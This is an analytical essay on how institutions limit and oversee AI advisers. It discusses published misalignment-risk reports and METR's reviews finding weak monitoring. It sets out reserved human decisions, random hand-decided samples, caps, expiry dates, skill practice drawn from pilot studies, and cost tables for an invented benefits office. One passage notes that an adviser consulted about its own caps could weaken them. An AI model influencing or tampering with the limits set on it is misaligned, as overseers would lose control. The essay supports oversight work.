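### What outsiders can see

AI companies publish more about their internal use of AI than most organisations do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of internal use and reviews of code changes, and includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. It also discloses some embarrassing failures, including one in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

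Other companies have also become more open. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from agents inside AI companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI speeds up its own research. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of models' research judgement, cites that account.

Outside reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training.

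Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing.

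If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, it will probably rise as they improve. As the models get better, staff will also be tempted to check them less. The company would then need stronger safeguards just as people became less able to tell whether the safeguards worked.

The public version of a report can also sound more certain than the private one. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning that models may be starting to improve themselves. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but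 thought Anthropic might already have crossed the warning threshold.

Readers can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

The concern that disclosure would help competitors is reasonable for training methods, but much less so for measures of reliance. The published figures mostly measure speed and give little information about how well people check the work. An AI company could report what share of its safety-critical code a person had read, how many planted mistakes its reviewers caught, and how well they worked without AI. A competitor would learn little from these figures about how to build a better model.

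## Limits on AI influence, and the ability to work without it

Drills, second reviewers and automated checks aim to catch bad advice. To prepare for bad advice that they miss, an institution can keep some decisions away from the AI adviser, keep staff who can do the work alone, and rehearse working without the system. These measures cost money and, where the adviser is more accurate than people, lead to fewer correct decisions.

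### Decisions reserved for people

The measures Prégent and Grinbaum list include a written policy on which high-risk or sensitive decisions must involve human judgement. That requirement is weak, because a reviewer could meet it by glancing at a recommendation and clicking "approve". The invented benefits office could adopt a stricter rule, under which a caseworker decides every fraud accusation from the original documents without seeing an AI recommendation. The rule would also have to exclude AI-written summaries of the file, because a summary can influence a decision as much as a recommendation can.

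The office also needs a way to tell which claims the rule covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a Singaporean framework that recommends human approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour by the AI agent, and anything beyond limits that users have set. Prégent and Grinbaum suggest that the AI system could identify high-impact decisions and require a person to take part. But if the system misjudged how much a claim mattered, the safeguard would fail too. A rule such as "every claim that could lead to an eviction" is cruder, but a clerk can apply it without the system's help.

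### Fixed shares, caps and expiry dates

Deciding a fixed share of cases without AI can reveal bad advice that no reviewer notices. Suppose the invented office picks 100 claims a week at random for caseworkers to decide alone. The adviser then develops a fault, and refusals among the other 900 claims rise from 20% to 30%, while refusals in the random group stay at 20%. After two weeks, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison would not reveal a slant that affected only a few claims, and it wouldn't work if caseworkers chose which claims to take.

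Capping how much one system may decide limits the damage from a fault. If no adviser could handle more than half of the hypothetical office's claims, a fault in one would affect at most 500 claims a week, unless another adviser had the same fault.

Expiry dates keep a delegation from continuing just because nobody has reconsidered it. The adviser loses its role on a set date unless somebody makes the case for renewal, whereas in an ordinary annual review it keeps the role if the managers do nothing. The case for renewal could rest on recent drill results and a comparison with the claims decided by hand. A change of model should end the delegation early.

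Expiry dates on an AI adviser's permissions limit its influence only if the institution can do the work itself. If all the permissions lapsed on the same day, the invented office would fall 800 claims behind in a week, so its managers would renew them whatever the evidence. The office could instead stagger the expiry dates by type of claim, so that it could cope if one permission lapsed.

The Singapore Consensus supports giving agents more autonomy by relaxing approval requirements as they prove reliable. It also acknowledges that governance has not kept up with how organisations grant and adjust that autonomy.

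### Who sets the limits

Limits on an AI adviser offer little protection if the adviser can influence them. In Oberman's model, a cap on the adviser's influence gives a guarantee only because the conversation between the adviser and the user can't change it. For example, a manager who asks the adviser whether the cap is still necessary gives the adviser a way to change it.

The Singapore Consensus describes guidance that shutdown controls should run on separate infrastructure that an agent can't tamper with. Separating an institution's managers from its AI adviser is harder, because the managers may use the adviser to summarise the evidence, draft the options and write the minutes. Legislators and auditors may use the same model. Oberman leaves open whether any cap can stay independent when a whole society uses such systems.

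Partial separation is possible. The invented office's board could set the limits in a meeting where nobody uses AI, using figures from an outside auditor. It could also let any manager tighten a limit immediately but require a three-month wait and outside approval to loosen one. The wait and approval would slow a gradual loosening in which each step might look reasonable. For example, if managers cut the share of claims decided by hand by a fifth each year, it would fall from 10% to about 1% in ten years.

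Asking a different company's model for a second opinion would help less than it seems, because models may share preferences and blind spots. Managers also have an incentive to loosen limits, since the savings appear in their budgets.

### Keeping people in practice

Oberman notes that limiting an AI's influence with a cap or a memory reset does not prevent people's unaided ability from declining with disuse. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. They base this recommendation on earlier research and have not tested it themselves.

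Airlines have faced the same problem for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. The captain should decide when conditions are suitable. The guidance warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

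If practice is left to people's discretion, they may choose the easier kind. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, surveyed 16 airline pilots and tested them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, while leaving on the flight director, which shows what control movements to make. Only two ever switched off both for practice, and none practised navigating without the flight computer. When the researchers took that computer away, only one pilot completed the test without a significant navigation error.

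The study offers little evidence that the practice pilots did get helped them. The researchers made instruments fail and disabled the alerts that would normally flag the failures. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in training did no better on any of the three failures than the other nine. But with so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers did not assign practice at random. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures. The FAA is similarly concerned that pilots know many hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not show their underlying skill.

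This is weaker evidence that practice helps than the earlier finding that recent flying predicted how well pilots flew a manual approach. Practice may help mainly with the specific tasks people practise. If so, an office's unaided work should include awkward claims, such as files with a missing medical report, as well as simple renewals.

How often people need to practise probably depends on the skill. Deciding claims is mostly mental work, and mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots became significantly worse at the mental parts of flying after four months without practice. Practice every week or two therefore seems a better starting point than an annual refresher.

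People also need to learn a skill before they can maintain it. Casner and colleagues caution that their recommendations assume pilots have already mastered manual flying. The invented office could have recruits decide claims without the adviser for their first six months. If two of its ten reviewers left each year, it would have an average of one recruit in training at a time.

### What it would cost to decide claims by hand

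In the invented office, deciding 10% of claims by hand would mean 100 claims a week. At 20 claims each, this takes five full-time caseworkers, who cost $10,000 a week. The other 900 claims need only nine of the ten reviewers, so the net cost is four posts, or $8,000 a week.

The table compares this with an option that takes less staff time, in which staff decide only 20 claims a week by hand in total, or about two each. The comparison assumes that staff take turns at the unaided work and that this keeps them at their old pace of 20 claims a week each. Reviewers who never practise manage only 15.

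| Invented office | No claims by hand | 20 a week by hand | 100 a week by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Staff cost per week | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 |
| Claims decided per week if the adviser fails | 150 | 220 | 280 |
| Backlog after four weeks | 3,400 | 3,120 | 2,880 |
| Backlog after six months | 22,100 | 20,280 | 18,720 |

As before, suppose that an undecided claim costs $5,000 and a wrong decision costs $10,000. A caseworker gets 20% of claims wrong, so each extra claim decided during a failure saves $3,000 on average. Deciding 100 claims a week by hand costs $416,000 a year and saves $390,000 for each week that the adviser is unavailable, so this option would break even if the adviser were unavailable for a little over a week a year. The cheaper option would break even at about half a week a year, because most of its benefit comes from keeping the existing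 staff in practice.

But these figures include only salaries. The adviser gets 95% of claims right and a caseworker gets 80% right, so deciding 100 claims a week by hand also leads to 15 extra mistakes a week. Those mistakes cost $150,000, almost 19 times the cost of the four posts.

The office could avoid most of these mistakes by showing caseworkers the recommendation after they have decided. They would disagree with the adviser on about 23 of the 100 claims, and a colleague could settle those. Seeing the recommendations would also give caseworkers feedback on their own mistakes. However, the adviser would then influence the final decisions again, so this would preserve the caseworkers' skill without limiting the adviser's influence. The caseworkers' original decisions would still be useful for detecting a slant in the adviser's recommendations.

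The calculation also leaves out how the cost of a late claim changes with the length of the delay. A claim one day late costs far less than $5,000, and one six months late may cost much more. It also omits the benefits to the office of having experienced people to train new staff and a better bargaining position with its supplier. But processing even 100 claims a week by hand would cut the six-month backlog by only about 15%. To maintain normal service during a long failure, an institution would need either a much larger reserve of staff or another adviser.

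### Exercises, second suppliers and exit plans

Switching the adviser off for a day is a cheap way to test whether these measures work. The invented office's ten reviewers would decide about 40 claims that day instead of 200. Clearing the other 160 afterwards would take 64 hours of overtime, or $3,200 at normal pay. Managers might discover that the handbook is out of date or that only the adviser can open certain files.

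The FAA's worry about familiar exercises applies here too. If managers announce the date and choose a quiet Friday, staff may prepare and do better than they would in a real failure. The office could start with announced exercises and then hold some without warning, excluding urgent claims. It should also block other AI systems during the exercise, because staff may otherwise switch to another chatbot instead of working without AI.

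A second supplier is more useful if the office already sends it some claims every week, because staff then know how to use its system and managers know how accurate it is. The office also needs to own its data in a form that another system can read. The data should include past recommendations and overrides as well as claimants' files.

EU financial law already requires much of this planning. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must test these plans, review them periodically, identify alternatives, and work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house. Their contracts must provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format and, for critical services, a transition period.

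A public benefits office is outside these rules but could write similar terms into its contract. The rules are mainly about keeping technology running, so a bank could probably comply by planning to replace one AI adviser with another. The rules don't require the bank to keep employees who could make the decisions themselves.

### Restraint in the product

Anthropic and OpenAI have published guidelines that discourage their models from building unhealthy reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to avoid flattery, and an October 2025 revision added guidance against encouraging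 isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These guidelines are mainly about individuals, and the test of reflection is hard to apply to an institution. The invented office's managers might endorse a dependence that saves them money, while claimants would object if they knew how long a failure would delay their payments.

Anthropic's constitution also says that people can reasonably depend on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. The second condition is hard to meet, since Jones and colleagues found that people relied less on a bad assistant only when they got feedback.

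Evidence about whether models comply is limited. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models support users' control over their own lives, including by encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It used simulated requests, and another AI model scored the responses. Support was low to moderate overall and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The tested models are now old, and the benchmark did not measure whether anyone became dependent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of an adviser working inside an institution.

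An office can more easily check the design of the product it buys. Prégent and Grinbaum recommend interfaces that discourage hasty approval and systems that do not penalise users for rejecting suggestions. If the invented office's software let reviewers approve with one click but required a written reason for every override, it would penalise disagreement. The office could see this in a demonstration and ask the supplier to change it.

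### Where limits are worth the cost

The main argument against limits is that they lead to more mistakes. When a caseworker in the invented office decides a claim alone, the expected cost of mistakes rises by $1,500 and the staff cost rises by $80. As AI advisers improve, the loss from each decision reserved for people grows.

It may seem obvious that people should make the decisions with the highest stakes, but high stakes alone don't justify this. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the adviser has a hidden fault and gets every claim of a certain kind wrong. Otherwise it gets 5% wrong. A caseworker who gets 20% wrong does better only if

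*q + 0.05·(1 − q) > 0.20*

This requires *q* to be above about 16%. The condition does not depend on how serious a mistake is, because higher stakes make both the caseworker's and the adviser's mistakes worse.

High stakes justify getting both judgements. If one kind of mistake is much harder to reverse than the other, the institution can require the person and the adviser to agree before it risks that mistake. In the invented office, a family might lose its home because of a wrongful refusal, while the office can often recover a wrongful payment. The table assumes that a caseworker judges each claim before seeing the advice, that errors are independent, and that each side is equally accurate on eligible and ineligible claims.

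| Rule (invented office) | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid | Eligible people refused if a faulty adviser refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser decides | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Caseworker decides | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Refuse only if both agree | 1% | 24% | 20% |

Requiring the adviser and the caseworker to agree protects eligible people better than relying on either alone. It also limits the harm from a faulty adviser as much as a full ban on its advice would. But it leads to more wrongful payments and takes two hours of a caseworker's time per claim, so it suits only a small number of cases.

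For decisions that are easy to reverse, the office could let the adviser decide and spend the savings on quick appeals. It can also make some decisions easier to reverse. The Singapore Consensus describes proposals to group an AI agent's actions so that people can undo them together. Similarly, the office could keep paying existing claimants for two weeks after a refusal, which would give them time to appeal before they missed a rent payment.

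The case for reserving a decision entirely for people is strongest where nobody can show that the adviser is more accurate. Such decisions include what a vague eligibility rule should mean, since there may be no right answer to compare with the adviser's. They also include decisions about the adviser itself, such as whether to renew its contract or raise its cap.
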